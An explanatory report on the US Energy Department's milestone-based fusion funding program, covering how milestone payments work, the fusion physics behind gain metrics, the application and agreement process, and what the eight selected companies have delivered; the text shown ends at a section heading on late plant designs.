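# Milestone payments to private fusion companies, and whether the method could fund AI safety research

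## What is a milestone payment, and what must a fusion company prove to earn one?

In October 2026 Xcimer Energy, a Denver company that wants to build laser-driven fusion power plants, announced an agreement with the US Department of Energy for up to $30.5 million. The department will pay the money only as Xcimer achieves milestones that both sides have agreed on, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026). Conner Galloway, Xcimer's chief executive, said the arrangement would speed up the work "while keeping the majority of the investment and risk in the private sector".

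A milestone payment is a sum, agreed in advance, that a funder pays a recipient only after someone has verified a stated result. NASA used the method from 2006 to get private companies to develop cargo spacecraft. The Energy Department adopted it for fusion in its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program (the Milestone program), and in 2023 it chose eight companies, including Xcimer. Together they could earn up to $46 million in the first 18 months, of which Xcimer's share was $9 million.

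### Five ways to pay for research

Governments and foundations have several older ways to pay for work with an uncertain outcome. A grant supports work that a researcher has proposed. Under a cost-plus contract, the funder repays a contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. A prize goes to whoever first meets a published target. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price if somebody develops it. Donors have used one to encourage the supply of pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries.

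| Instrument | Who bears the loss if the work fails | When the money moves | Who defines success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | Before or during the work | The researcher proposes aims, and the funder's reviewers judge the proposal |
| Cost-plus contract | The funder, overruns included | As the contractor reports its costs | The funder, in a specification |
| Milestone payment | The company for the stage in progress, the funder for stages it has already paid for | After each verified result | Both sides, by negotiation before the work starts |
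| Prize | Every competitor that does not win | Once, after somebody wins | The sponsor |
| Advance market commitment | The developer, until it has a product to sell | When the funder buys the product | The funder, in a product specification |

Suppose a company and the department agree that a test should cost $10 million and that the department will pay $4 million if it succeeds. If the test succeeds but costs $15 million, the department still pays $4 million, and the company's share rises from $6 million to $11 million. If the test fails, the department pays nothing. Had the department instead promised to reimburse 40 percent of costs, it would owe $6 million for the $15 million test whether or not it succeeded.

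The Department of Energy's *Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2022), the announcement that invited applications, offered companies either fixed sums or reimbursement. The department expected most or all of them to take the fixed sums, with private money covering more than half of each project's cost. Companies that chose reimbursement had to submit detailed budgets and follow federal cost principles. The department could relax or drop such requirements for companies on fixed sums, which makes sense because a funder that pays for results has much less reason to check how the money was spent.

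Staged payment still leaves the funder with some risk. A company can be paid for four milestones and then fail at the fifth, in which case the public has paid for part of a project that nobody finishes. How much the public loses depends on whether the earlier results are useful on their own.

The main drawback for the company is that it must find the cash to reach a milestone before it can collect the payment. For a startup, that usually means selling new shares, which dilutes the existing owners. If investors put $10 million into a company they value at $90 million, they own a tenth of it afterwards, and every existing owner's stake shrinks by a tenth. The milestone payment itself is "non-dilutive" because the government takes no equity, so a $10 million payment leaves the owners' stakes unchanged. *A Guide to Federal Non-Dilutive Funding for Life Sciences Companies*, from the accounting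 firm BDO, explains the term, which applies equally to fusion.

The payments are still small compared with what investors supply. The American Nuclear Society's *Xcimer raises $100 million to invest in inertial fusion laser tech* reports a financing round eleven times as large as the company's $9 million first-phase award. Since a company needs investors' cash to reach the milestone, the federal payment cannot replace a round like that, but it can make the next one smaller.

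### The reaction, and two ways to hold the fuel

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Nearly all serious plans for a first power plant use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they produce a helium nucleus and a neutron, which together weigh slightly less than the original pair, and the missing mass becomes energy. The helium nucleus carries 3.5 million electronvolts (MeV) of that energy and the neutron carries 14.1 MeV. Because the helium nucleus is electrically charged, it can stay in the fuel and keep it hot, while the uncharged neutron carries its four-fifths of the energy out into whatever surrounds the fuel.

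The hard part is getting the nuclei to meet, because both have a positive charge and repel each other. The fuel therefore has to be extremely hot. At such temperatures it becomes a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and no solid container can hold it.

Magnetic confinement uses magnetic fields to bend the paths of the plasma's charged particles and keep them off the walls. The most developed device of this type is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel. Its plasma is far thinner than air, so it has to keep its heat for a long time, on the order of a second, for enough nuclei to fuse. Kim Budil, who directs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, called this "low and slow" fusion at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *Science Fair Series* (2026). As of 2025, the highest energy gain in any tokamak was still the one recorded in 1997 by the Joint European Torus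 (JET) in England, which released about 64 percent as much fusion energy as its heating systems put in.

In inertial confinement, the fuel fuses in a fraction of a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, 192 laser beams enter a small metal cylinder and heat its inner wall, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a peppercorn-sized capsule inside, and the recoil crushes the fuel inward. Budil recalled that John Nuckolls, the Livermore physicist who proposed the idea about sixty years ago, predicted that it would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. It took about two million. Under a fixed-sum agreement, a company that made such an error would have to cover the extra cost itself.

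### Temperature, the Lawson parameter and Q

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what any fusion device would have to achieve, whatever its method of confinement. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) sets out the modern version, and the Energy Department refers Milestone applicants to it for definitions.

The first requirement is temperature. A hot plasma loses energy as radiation and gains energy from the helium nuclei that fusion produces. Both rates grow with the square of the density, so the temperature at which they balance doesn't depend on density. For deuterium and tritium, it is 4.3 thousand electronvolts (keV), or about 50 million degrees Celsius. Below that, the fuel cannot keep itself hot, even if it loses no heat in any other way. Magnetic devices aim for roughly 10 to 20 keV.

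Real plasmas do leak. The energy confinement time, τ, measures how long a plasma takes to lose as much heat as it contains. In a steady plasma the heat coming in (from the helium nuclei and from outside equipment) must equal the heat going out (as radiation and leakage). Writing that balance down and dividing by the square of the density n gives:

nτ = 3T / [(f + 1/Q) · R · E/4 − C√T]

Here T is the temperature, E the energy released by one reaction, f the fraction of that energy carried by the helium (one fifth), R a measure of how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and C a constant for radiation. Q is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel. The product on the left, density times confinement time, is the Lawson parameter. At the most favorable temperature, about 26 keV, an idealized plasma needs a Lawson parameter of 2.5 × 10¹⁹ seconds per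 cubic meter to reach Q = 1. It needs about six times that for ignition in the physicist's sense, where the plasma heats itself and Q becomes infinite.

So a thin plasma that lasts and a dense one that does not can reach the same gain. Temperature admits no such trade, and this creates a trap for anyone reading claims of progress. Researchers often multiply density, time and temperature into one number, the triple product. The MagLIF experiment at Sandia National Laboratories has passed 10²¹ on this scale, a value that charts of magnetic fusion associate with Q = 1, but its fuel reached only 2.6 keV and the charts assume about 20. In Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, the two warn that temperature deserves careful scrutiny in any triple-product claim. (By then Hsu worked for Lowercarbon Capital, one of Xcimer's investors.)

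### The December 2022 shot

On December 5, 2022, the National Ignition Facility became the first fusion experiment to pass Q = 1. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) to the target and the fuel released 3.15 MJ, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE National Laboratory Makes History by Achieving Fusion Ignition* (2022). That makes Q about 1.5.

Two other ratios describe the same shot. Only about 0.25 MJ reached the fuel capsule, and the fusion yield was more than ten times that. But the laser drew about 300 MJ from the electricity grid, as Mark Herrmann of Livermore told Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022), and the yield was 1 percent of that. All three ratios are correct, but each divides the same 3.15 MJ yield by a different energy input, so a milestone worded only as "achieve energy gain" would leave room to choose among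 them.

Q conventionally uses the middle figure, the energy that arrives at the target or, in a magnetic device, at the plasma. It is a good measure of how well the physics works, and it leaves out the machinery on either side. What a power company cares about is plant gain: the electricity a plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it feeds back to run itself. Wurzel and Hsu, who call this engineering gain, derive it as

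plant gain = (efficiency of turning heat into electricity) × (efficiency of turning electricity into heating) × (Q + 1) − 1

A conventional steam turbine turns about 40 percent of heat into electricity, so it would have recovered about 2 MJ of the 300 MJ used for the 2022 shot, for a plant gain just above minus one. Livermore built the laser for weapons research and did not design it to be efficient. Wurzel and Hsu expect the lasers in fusion plants to turn 10 percent of their electricity into light. With such a laser, Q would have to reach about 24 for the plant to power itself, and about 100 for the plant to be practical. The heating systems of magnetic devices waste less energy, so a Q of about 20 should be enough for a practical magnetic plant.

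Livermore improved on its first success with a shot in April 2025 that put 2.08 MJ on target and reached a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). That works out to about 8.6 MJ of fusion energy. If the laser drew as much electricity from the grid as in 2022, the fusion energy was still less than 3 percent of the electricity used.

### What a pilot plant needs besides gain

The Milestone program aims for a fusion pilot plant, which would make net electricity before anyone builds commercial plants. The Energy Department's announcement gives the example of a plant that produces more than 50 megawatts of electricity for more than three hours without a break, with a path to a full year of operation, at a cost low enough to attract private money.

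Three hours is a long time for a fusion device. To supply 50 megawatts for that long from shots the size of Livermore's 2025 record, a laser plant would need to fire around fifteen times a second, and more often to power itself as well. Each shot would need a new, precisely placed target that cost no more than the few cents' worth of electricity the shot produced. A tokamak would need to keep its plasma stable for hours, while existing machines manage seconds or minutes.

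A plant must also carry the intense heat on the surfaces facing the plasma to a turbine without letting those surfaces melt. Deeper in, neutrons knock atoms out of place in the structural metal and make some of it radioactive. Engineers do not yet have enough test data to certify materials for years under these conditions.

Tritium is also scarce, because it decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly occurs in nature. A plant has to make its own by surrounding the fuel with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons strike it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and yields one neutron. Some neutrons will miss the lithium, so the blanket also needs a material that multiplies neutrons, or the plant will run out of fuel.

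Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain, economics and public acceptance as three equally important measures of progress. They note that most private companies have chosen designs with weaker plasma results so far because they expect those designs to be cheaper or easier to build. A program that paid for energy gain alone would favor the designs with the best plasma results, which may turn out to be the wrong ones to build.

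The Energy Department urged applicants to propose milestones for plasma conditions and for Q above 1, but also for heat exhaust, the fuel cycle and other key technologies. It accepted business and financing milestones too. Within 18 months, every company also had to deliver a preconceptual design, which is an early, low-detail plan of its pilot plant, and a roadmap of the research still needed to build it. The completion criterion for both was a written report and an oral presentation to the department, so a company could meet it without producing any fusion energy. The department approved Xcimer's design and roadmap for its planned Athena plant in June 2026, four months before the company announced the $30.5 million agreement.

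## How does the Energy Department's fusion program work, from application to payment?

In 2025 Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, earned $8 million from the Energy Department by showing that a magnet worked. The company had built the magnet for SPARC, a tokamak meant to reach a Q above 1, and had tested it for a month. Congress had created the program nearly five years earlier, and Commonwealth went through every stage of the process in that time. *If scaled up, DOE Milestone program could truly catalyze fusion energy*, a post by the company, describes much of that process and argues for giving the program more money.

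### The law and its goals

Congress set up the program in section 2008 of the Energy Act of 2020, which became law that December. A draft that the House Rules Committee posted in September 2020 gave the program's purpose as developing a US-based fusion power industry, and allowed the department three months to start. Congress first funded the program in the 2022 budget, and the department invited applications 21 months after the act became law.

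The current law governing the program is in the U.S. Code's *Fusion energy* section. Companies propose milestones, with timelines and total costs, and the secretary of energy decides the final list after a technical review. A company pays all its own costs until it reaches a milestone or, if it has chosen reimbursement, until the department has checked its expenses. The secretary may allow "small amounts of flexibility" as a project matures. If a company misses its milestones, the secretary may end the partnership and spend the remaining money on other fusion projects.

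Congress also requires the department to hire the National Academy of Sciences to compare the program with the department's traditional ways of funding research. The department must do so within four years of setting the program's first three milestones. If the four years began when the companies signed their agreements in mid-2024, the deadline is mid-2028.

The law authorizes up to $415 million through fiscal year 2027, but the department can spend only what Congress appropriates in yearly budgets. Congress had appropriated $90 million by June 2024, Andrew Holland of the Fusion Industry Association told Behr (2024) in *White House forges deals with fusion pioneers*.

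The department took its technical goals, including a pilot plant that supplies 50 megawatts for three hours, from *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid*, a 2021 report by the National Academies. The report divides the work into conceptual design, preliminary design, final design and construction, in that order. After the preliminary design stage, engineers hold a preliminary design review to decide whether the design is sound enough to work out in full detail. The Academies wanted companies to demonstrate prototypes of the critical technologies by that review. The Milestone program stops there, so it doesn't pay for final design or construction.

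When the US program opened, the British government was spending £220 million on the concept design of a single prototype plant and had just picked a site for it in Nottinghamshire. The United States had no plan to back a particular plant, AIP reported at the time. Its companies would compete, each with its own design.

### Applying

The department published its call for applications on September 22, 2022, with full applications due December 15. Each company first had to send a four-page outline, and the department replied within two weeks to encourage or discourage a full application.

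Applicants chose between two tiers. Tier 1 was for companies that could show a plausible path to a successful preliminary design review by the late 2020s, for a plant that could start running by the early 2030s. Tier 2 was for companies that first needed to improve fusion performance significantly, by the mid or late 2020s. Their design reviews would follow in the early 2030s and their plants in the late 2030s. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) suggests thinking of Tier 2 as about five years behind Tier 1. Commonwealth plans to put electricity on the Virginia grid in the early 2030s, which matches the Tier 1 timetable.

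Each Tier 2 applicant defined in numbers what would count as a significant improvement. This was hard to avoid, since laser and tokamak companies have very different starting points, but it meant that each applicant drafted the standard by which the department would later judge it. Competition discouraged easy standards, because a company that promised little would look weak next to its rivals.

Reviewers scored the applications on four criteria:

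| Criterion | Weight | What reviewers looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific and technical viability | 30% | The plant concept compared with others, the proposed milestones, the team and its facilities |
| Commercialization viability | 30% | The likely cost of electricity, licensing, waste, commercial partners |
| Business and financial viability | 30% | Money raised so far, plans to raise more, the quality of the management |
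| Community benefits plan | 10% | Work with local communities, jobs and training, diversity |

Physics and engineering made up less than a third of a company's score. For this reason, Congress had required the panel to include people from the private sector and the investment community as well as fusion scientists. Applicants had to name their investors where they could and give the size of each funding round. A company with excellent plasma physics but no credible way to finance a plant could expect to lose.

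After the written review, the department invited finalists to present for an hour and answer questions for another hour. The official who made the final choice could also consider factors besides the scores, including the variety of technical approaches, the geographic spread, and how much private money would accompany each federal dollar.

Successful companies would work in three budget periods of 18, 18 and 24 months, five years in all. The department committed money only to the first. Funding for the later periods depends on the company continuing to meet its milestones and Congress continuing to appropriate money.

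### Two kinds of agreement

The Energy Act called for an other transaction, a federal agreement that is neither a standard contract nor a grant. The department's version is the technology investment agreement. It comes in a fixed-support form, for companies that take fixed sums, and an expenditure-based form, for those that choose reimbursement. The two forms also differ in how much of the cost the company must find from non-federal sources:

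| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-support | More than half | More than half |
| Expenditure-based | At least half | At least half, but the department may accept as little as 20% |

A poorly funded Tier 2 company could join the program by covering 20 percent of the cost if it persuaded the department that a half share was impracticable. It then had to follow federal accounting rules and accept a closer inspection of its books.

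A company could count contributions in kind, such as equipment, toward its share. It did not need to have the cash when it applied. A letter from a credible investor who intended to provide the money was enough.

The requirement also applies to the whole project, not to each milestone, so the department can pay most of the cost of one milestone if the company pays more for the others. Congress isn't guaranteed to fund the later years, and a company that doubts it will has a reason to ask for its largest federal shares early. The department allowed the federal share to vary between milestones and invited applicants to explain any variation.

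Commonwealth says it is paying more than two-thirds of the cost of its first-phase milestones. It can earn up to $15 million from the department in that phase, so the milestones must cost more than $45 million in total.

### The milestone table

Every applicant had to fill in a table with one row for each milestone. The columns give the milestone's completion criteria, its estimated total cost, the federal share the company is asking for, and the quarter in which it is due, counted from the award date. The table below has the same format. Its first row is invented, and the other three are the milestones every company had to include.

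| Milestone | Completion criteria | Total cost | Federal share | Quarter due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size magnet test (invented) | Magnet holds its design field for 24 hours | $12 million | $5 million | 5 |
| Preconceptual design | Written report and oral presentation | Company proposes | Company proposes | 6 at the latest |
| Technology roadmap | Written report and oral presentation | Company proposes | Company proposes | 6 at the latest |
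| Final milestone | Written report and oral presentation showing a successful preliminary design review (Tier 1) or a significant performance improvement (Tier 2) | Company proposes | Company proposes | 20 at the latest |

The required rows have the loosest criteria, so payment depends on the judgment of the people who read the report, but the criteria for hardware can be numerical.

Companies also had to include at least one milestone a year from their community benefits plans. This is why Commonwealth's early payments included one for working with local communities and training workers. The company received $1.7 million for that milestone and one other, applying for a license to handle radioactive materials in Massachusetts, before it was paid for the magnet.

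The department recommended, but did not require, milestones for energy gain, which a company can show in two ways. It can reach a Q above 1, meaning that its device releases more fusion energy than it takes in, with the fuel its power plant will burn. Or it can reach the equivalent with deuterium alone, which contains no radioactive tritium and gives off far fewer neutrons. In that case the company measures its plasma's temperature, density and confinement time and calculates the Q that the same conditions would have produced with the power plant's fuel. The equivalent test is cheaper and easier to license, but it relies on a calculation and doesn't require any device to achieve a Q above 1.

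Even Tier 1 companies did not have to reach Q above 1 within the five years. Officials "strongly encouraged" them to show the equivalent before their preliminary design reviews, where the National Academies had also placed that step.

### When a milestone succeeds, slips or fails

Take the invented magnet test, and suppose that $3 million of its $12 million cost goes to a national laboratory that runs part of the work. Under a fixed-support agreement the possible outcomes look like this:

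| Outcome | Company spends | Department pays | Company's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on time and on budget | $12 million | $5 million in quarter 5 | $7 million |
| Succeeds two quarters late, $2 million over budget | $14 million | $5 million in quarter 7 | $9 million |
| Fails | $12 million | Nothing | $12 million |

A delay costs the company more than the $2 million. The company was counting on $5 million in quarter 5, perhaps to pay for the next milestone, and now has to find that money elsewhere for six months. A startup with little cash might have to sell shares sooner than it wanted, and at a lower price because it just missed a deadline.

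The laboratory receives its $3 million in all three cases. The national laboratories' operating contracts do not allow them to accept payment by milestone, so a company has to pay its laboratory partners whether or not the test works. Officials confirmed that the company may have to pay them before it receives anything from the department. The company and its investors therefore bear the risk, even when the test fails because of the laboratory's work.

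The consequences of missing a milestone are less certain than the table suggests. The law lets the secretary end the partnership. But when applicants asked about late or missed milestones, officials said they would handle them case by case and wanted projects to succeed "within reasonable adherence" to the original budgets and plans. They also said that milestones might change during the project. Some discretion is sensible in research, because a company may learn halfway through that a milestone no longer makes sense. But if companies come to expect the department to move deadlines, the threat of losing a payment will motivate them less.

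A near miss raises a similar problem. If the magnet holds its field for 22 hours instead of the required 24, the company has learned almost everything it wanted to know but has not met the criterion. According to Commonwealth, the department's experts either approve or disapprove a milestone, so the company can't receive partial payment. A company that foresees this will try to negotiate a 20-hour criterion.

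### Who may lead, and taking part for $0

Only a for-profit company could lead an application, but universities, nonprofit organizations and national laboratories could join as partners. Under the law behind the agreements, participants receive no money until they meet technical milestones, and the Department of Energy reasoned that only for-profit entities could work this way.

One reason the department required a for-profit lead was that a company can sell shares to pay for two years of work, while a university research group usually depends on grants that arrive before or during the work. This reasoning doesn't hold in every case, since a foundation or a university with a large endowment could also afford to wait for payment. The second reason was that the department's own regulations for technology investment agreements require a for-profit lead.

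Foreign companies could apply through a subsidiary incorporated in the United States if they did the work there or got a waiver. Tokamak Energy, a British company, joined the program through a subsidiary in West Virginia.

A company could also take part without any federal money. An applicant had pointed out that NASA, in its cargo program, had agreed to validate the milestones of companies it was not funding, to help them raise private money, and asked whether the department would do the same. Ten days before the deadline, the department published its answer, saying yes and promising to add the option to the call. A company that wanted only validation could enter $0 in the federal share column and leave out the budget documents. The department kept the right to turn such companies down.

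The option makes sense only if the department's approval is valuable by itself. Fusion investors often cannot judge a plasma experiment, and they know that the company reporting it wants their money, so a verdict from independent experts is useful to them. Benj Conway, chief executive of Zap Energy, said of its $5 million award, "The amount is less important than being part of the program" (Physics Today, *What's old is new in DOE's choice of fusion hopefuls*, 2023).

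### Eight winners and a year of negotiation

The department had expected to make three to five awards. One applicant wrote that some people in the industry predicted only one winner in Tier 1. On May 31, 2023, the department announced eight winners, which would share the $46 million.

The Department of Energy (2023) list covers most of the main ways to confine a plasma. Commonwealth and Tokamak Energy are developing tokamaks. Type One Energy and Princeton Stellarators (now Thea Energy) are working on stellarators, which are doughnut-shaped like tokamaks but use a twisted magnetic field to hold the plasma steady. Realta Fusion uses a magnetic mirror, a straight tube with strong fields at both ends that reflect particles back toward the middle. Zap Energy uses a Z pinch, in which an electric current runs through a thin column of plasma and the current's own magnetic field squeezes it. Focused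 Energy and Xcimer Energy use lasers. Physics Today noted that the stellarator, mirror and Z pinch had all been major programs at the department's laboratories before it mostly gave them up in favor of tokamaks.

Funding a variety of companies meant smaller awards. Commonwealth could earn $15 million in the first phase, Xcimer $9 million and Zap $5 million. That left an average of $3.4 million for each of the other five companies, less than the $5 million the department had said it expected its smallest award to be.

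Selection gave a company only the right to negotiate. The department and the companies still had to agree on the milestones, payments and legal terms. That took a year, until June 2024, for agreements whose first phase would last 18 months. The American Nuclear Society's *Fusion fired up* reported that some of the talks concerned the metrics. According to Behr, the two sides also had to resolve a disagreement over intellectual property.

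The companies would own their inventions, but there was disagreement about how much access the government would have to their patented technology and trade secrets. Under most federal research agreements, the government receives a free license to use any invention its money helped produce. Inventions are much of what investors are buying in a fusion startup without revenue, and investors will pay less if the government, which also runs fusion laboratories, can use those inventions too. Technology investment agreements allow the department to negotiate other terms, which is one reason for using them.

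Matt Miles, a senior vice president at Type One Energy, told Behr that the company had moved the department toward its own position. He argued that the private company takes the risk. A reasonable reply is that taxpayers still cover part of the cost of each success, and that the national laboratories and the other companies would make faster progress if they could see the results. But the strongest companies need the money least, so they may decline it if a funder insists on broad access. Miles spoke only for Type One, and the other seven companies negotiated their own agreements.

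The companies also had to settle terms with their laboratory partners. One applicant pointed out that the program protected data for 20 years, while a laboratory's usual agreement protects it for five. Officials left the companies and laboratories to resolve the difference.

Type One said it kept working during the negotiations. The department had reduced the risk of doing so by telling applicants that it could pay for milestones completed before signing, either at the time of the award or soon afterward, once someone had verified the results. The company would still lose the money it had spent on the work if the talks failed.

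### From completion report to payment

When a company believes it has reached a milestone, it sends the department a completion report. The department assembles a panel of outside experts, who compare the report with the criteria in the agreement. The Department of Energy's *New Awards from DOE Will Support Acceleration of Commercial Fusion Energy Toward Viability* (2025) calls this "independent, expert review". If the panel approves the milestone, the department pays.

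Commonwealth tested its magnet itself, and the panel evaluated the tests and their results. The panel included specialists in magnets, particle accelerators and materials, some of whom had built high-field magnets. In 2026 a panel of 14 examined the company's preconceptual design and technology roadmap for ARC, the power plant that is to follow SPARC. According to Commonwealth's *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*, that panel drew on a wider range of fields, including remote handling, the fuel cycle and commercial power plants.

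The two reviews required different kinds of judgment. For a magnet, the panel's main task is to check that the company properly measured whether it carries the agreed current at the agreed field. The ARC panel reviewed a preconceptual design for a plant that nobody has built. It had to judge whether the major systems were feasible and could work together, and equally competent experts might disagree about that.

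The Physics Today article reported in 2023 that companies would receive nothing until they had produced acceptable preconceptual designs and roadmaps. The agreements were more generous, since Commonwealth earned $9.7 million before the department approved its design.

Outsiders see little of this process. Each of the science and technology milestones the department announced in January 2025 had a number attached, but the numbers are usually the companies' protected information. For example, the department announced that Focused Energy had completed computer modeling of a "high-gain" laser target without giving the gain. Federal law also exempts some of the information companies submit under these agreements from freedom-of-information requests.

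Confidentiality protects trade secrets, and companies might refuse to take part without it. But the public has to trust the panel, because a reader can learn that a company passed but not whether the criteria were demanding. Investors can know more, because a company can show them its metrics in private.

After completing its first period, a company must negotiate new milestones with the department to enter the second, and Congress must have provided the money. Xcimer's $30.5 million agreement of October 2026 resulted from this process.

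The department has also reopened the program to new companies, with $10 million for them and $15 million for "capability enhancements" useful to companies in the program, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams*. In 2022 the department had ruled out funding single components, such as a system for handling tritium, unless they belonged to a particular plant design.

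### How the program differs from NASA's

Congress modeled the program on NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), which ran from 2006 to 2013 and led to supply flights to the International Space Station. The two programs pay companies in similar ways but differ in most other respects.

| Feature | COTS | Milestone program |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Space Act agreement, NASA's kind of other transaction | Technology investment agreement |
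| When the government pays | A fixed sum after each milestone | A fixed sum after each milestone, or reimbursement if the company prefers |
| Federal money | $788 million, with two funded companies at a time | $46 million for eight companies in the first 18 months, and $415 million authorized in total |
| Company's share | More than half for SpaceX and Orbital Sciences, the two companies that finished | More than half expected from every company with a fixed-support agreement |
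| Who verifies | Mainly NASA's own engineers | Outside experts whom the department assembles |
| What the public can see | NASA posted the agreements, including milestones and payments | The companies' metrics are usually confidential |
| Taking part without funding | Yes | Offered from December 2022 |
| Last milestone | A cargo flight to the space station | A design review, or better fusion performance |
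| Government as customer | Yes, under separate contracts for cargo flights | No |

In COTS, the government paid for nearly half of the development. In the fusion program, private money covers more than half of each project's cost, and the projects are only part of the companies' work. A senior government official told Behr that federal support was "not even at 10 percent" of the companies' whole budgets in 2024, and that the program would work better if the two sides came closer to equal shares.

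The two programs also differ in what a company must do to finish. A COTS company finished by delivering cargo to the station, which could be confirmed without a panel's judgment. A fusion company can complete all five years of the Milestone program with a well-reviewed design, without having built a plant.

The largest difference from NASA's program is that the Energy Department has not promised to buy anything from the companies. NASA needed cargo flights, and in December 2008 it signed contracts worth $3.5 billion for them with SpaceX and Orbital Sciences, years before either company's spacecraft had reached the space station. Both companies could then show investors and lenders a signed order. Fusion companies have to find their own customers, and electricity is harder to sell than cargo flights were, because utilities can already buy it from gas plants, solar farms and fission reactors.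 A federal promise to buy fusion power at the market price would add little. To help fusion companies as much as the cargo contracts helped SpaceX, the government would probably have to pay more than the market price until the plants became cheaper.

Commonwealth has instead asked for an expanded program that would share the cost of building the first commercial demonstration plants. Milestone payments would then continue past the design review into construction, when a company needs the most money. The company would still have to find buyers for its electricity.

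## What have the fusion companies delivered, and what have they been paid?

By early December 2026 the Energy Department (DOE) had approved pilot plant designs from four of the eight companies, and probably from a fifth. Only Xcimer had announced an agreement for the second phase. Public records cover only $9.7 million in payments, all to Commonwealth.

Commonwealth, Xcimer and Zap could together earn $29 million of the $46 million in first-phase money, leaving $17 million for the other five companies. Most entries in the table are based on the companies' own press releases, and companies do not have to announce missed milestones.

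| Company | Approach | First-phase award | Early milestones announced as met | Pilot plant design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Tokamak | Up to $15 million | License application, community and workforce program, magnet test (2025) | ARC, 400 MW. Approval announced August 2026 |
| Focused Energy | Lasers, with a proton beam to ignite the fuel | Part of the $17 million | Fuel target design, proton-focusing experiment (November 2024) | No approval announced |
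| Realta Fusion | Tandem mirror | Part of the $17 million | Computer model of the plasma (January 2025) | Hammir. Approval reported in 2026, on weak evidence |
| Thea Energy | Stellarator with flat coils | Part of the $17 million | Choice of plasma shapes, test of a single coil (January 2025) | Helios. Approved January 2026 |
| Tokamak Energy | Spherical tokamak | Part of the $17 million, amount not announced | None publicly known | 85 MW. No approval announced |
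| Type One Energy | Stellarator | Part of the $17 million, amount not announced | None publicly known | Infinity Two, 400 MW. No approval announced |
| Xcimer Energy | Lasers | Up to $9 million | Several, contents not announced | Athena. Approved June 2026 |
| Zap Energy | Z pinch | Up to $5 million | Three hours of repeated plasma shots (February 2025) | About 50 MW per module. Approved May 2026 |

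### Simulations, hardware and a license application

Focused Energy announced its first two milestones in November 2024. The company plans to compress a fuel pellet with lasers and then ignite it with a burst of protons. The protons must be tightly focused to reach a very small spot before the pellet flies apart.

For its first milestone, Focused Energy wrote a report on a target design that it expects to raise energy gain from the level Livermore has reached to the level a power plant needs. For its second, it used a laser at Colorado State University to accelerate protons and measured how well it could focus them. The campaign also tested whether the company's own workshop could make targets and align them at a high repetition rate (Focused Energy, 2024). Another DOE program, LaserNetUS, supplied the laser time, so the federal government contributed more to that result than the milestone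 payment.

The department confirmed both results in January 2025, along with three from Realta and Thea. It described each in a line or two and kept the numbers confidential, except for one from Realta, which had modeled plasmas that would "enable scientific energy gains of at least 5" in its type of machine (DOE, 2025). That machine, a tandem mirror, has a long central cell, where most of the fusion happens, and a shorter mirror at each end to reduce leakage. Realta modeled simple mirrors, the kind that would sit at the ends. The gain of 5 is a prediction for a machine nobody has built, and a practical magnetic plant would probably need a gain (Q) of about 20.

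Realta also has a physical result that was not among the five. In July 2024 it held a plasma in a 17-tesla field at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, using magnets from Commonwealth. The American Nuclear Society's *Realta Fusion secures HTS magnet supply* calls this the strongest steady magnetic field in any fusion plasma experiment. Commonwealth, which is also in the program, has since agreed to develop the magnets for Realta's prototypes and its plant.

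Thea's two milestones concerned the shape of its plasma and the magnets that produce that shape. For one, Thea chose a single family of magnetic fields from the many a stellarator can use, after comparing how well each held heat, how stable it was and what hardware it would require. The other was to design, build and run one superconducting coil. Most stellarators use large coils bent into complicated shapes, which are hard to manufacture. Thea wants to produce the same kind of field with many flat coils adjusted by software, so its approach depends on that coil working. The company later reported running an array of them.

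In February 2025, Zap Energy (2025) announced a milestone and, unusually, published what the department had required. Its test machine, Century, had to fire a plasma shot every ten seconds for three hours without failure, with at least 100,000 amperes going into each shot. Century fired all 1,080 shots. They took place inside a chamber with flowing liquid metal walls, which a Z-pinch plant would need to absorb heat and protect its structure.

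An outsider could check that milestone by counting shots and reading a current meter. They would learn little about fusion from it, though, because Century uses ordinary hydrogen and produces no fusion reactions. Zap was testing whether the power supplies, electrodes and liquid metal would survive repeated use. It runs its plasma physics experiments on other machines.

The highest published price for a single milestone is $8 million, for Commonwealth Fusion Systems' magnet. SPARC needs 18 of these D-shaped magnets, and the company stresses that the one it tested was a production unit. The test therefore showed that the company's factory could make a working magnet, which a prototype test would not have shown.

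Commonwealth had already received $1.7 million for its community and workforce program and its radioactive materials license. In 2025 the company wrote that the department had paid it for applying to the Massachusetts regulator for the license, which it had since received. In August 2026 it described the milestone as approval of the license. The earlier account is more specific about the payment. The difference matters when designing such a program because a company can control when it applies but not whether the regulator approves.

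As planned, none of the milestones that the companies or the department have described publicly required a fusion reaction. Jean Paul Allain, who heads the department's fusion office, said the first period was meant for companies to demonstrate "critical underlying technologies" on the way to a design. The department expected them to build and run larger, integrated experiments in the second, so the most informative tests of whether these machines can work are still to come.

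### Plant designs that came in after the deadline

The companies had 18 months to complete their preconceptual designs and technology roadmaps. If the 18 months are counted from June 2024, when the last negotiations ended, the deadline passed around December 2025.

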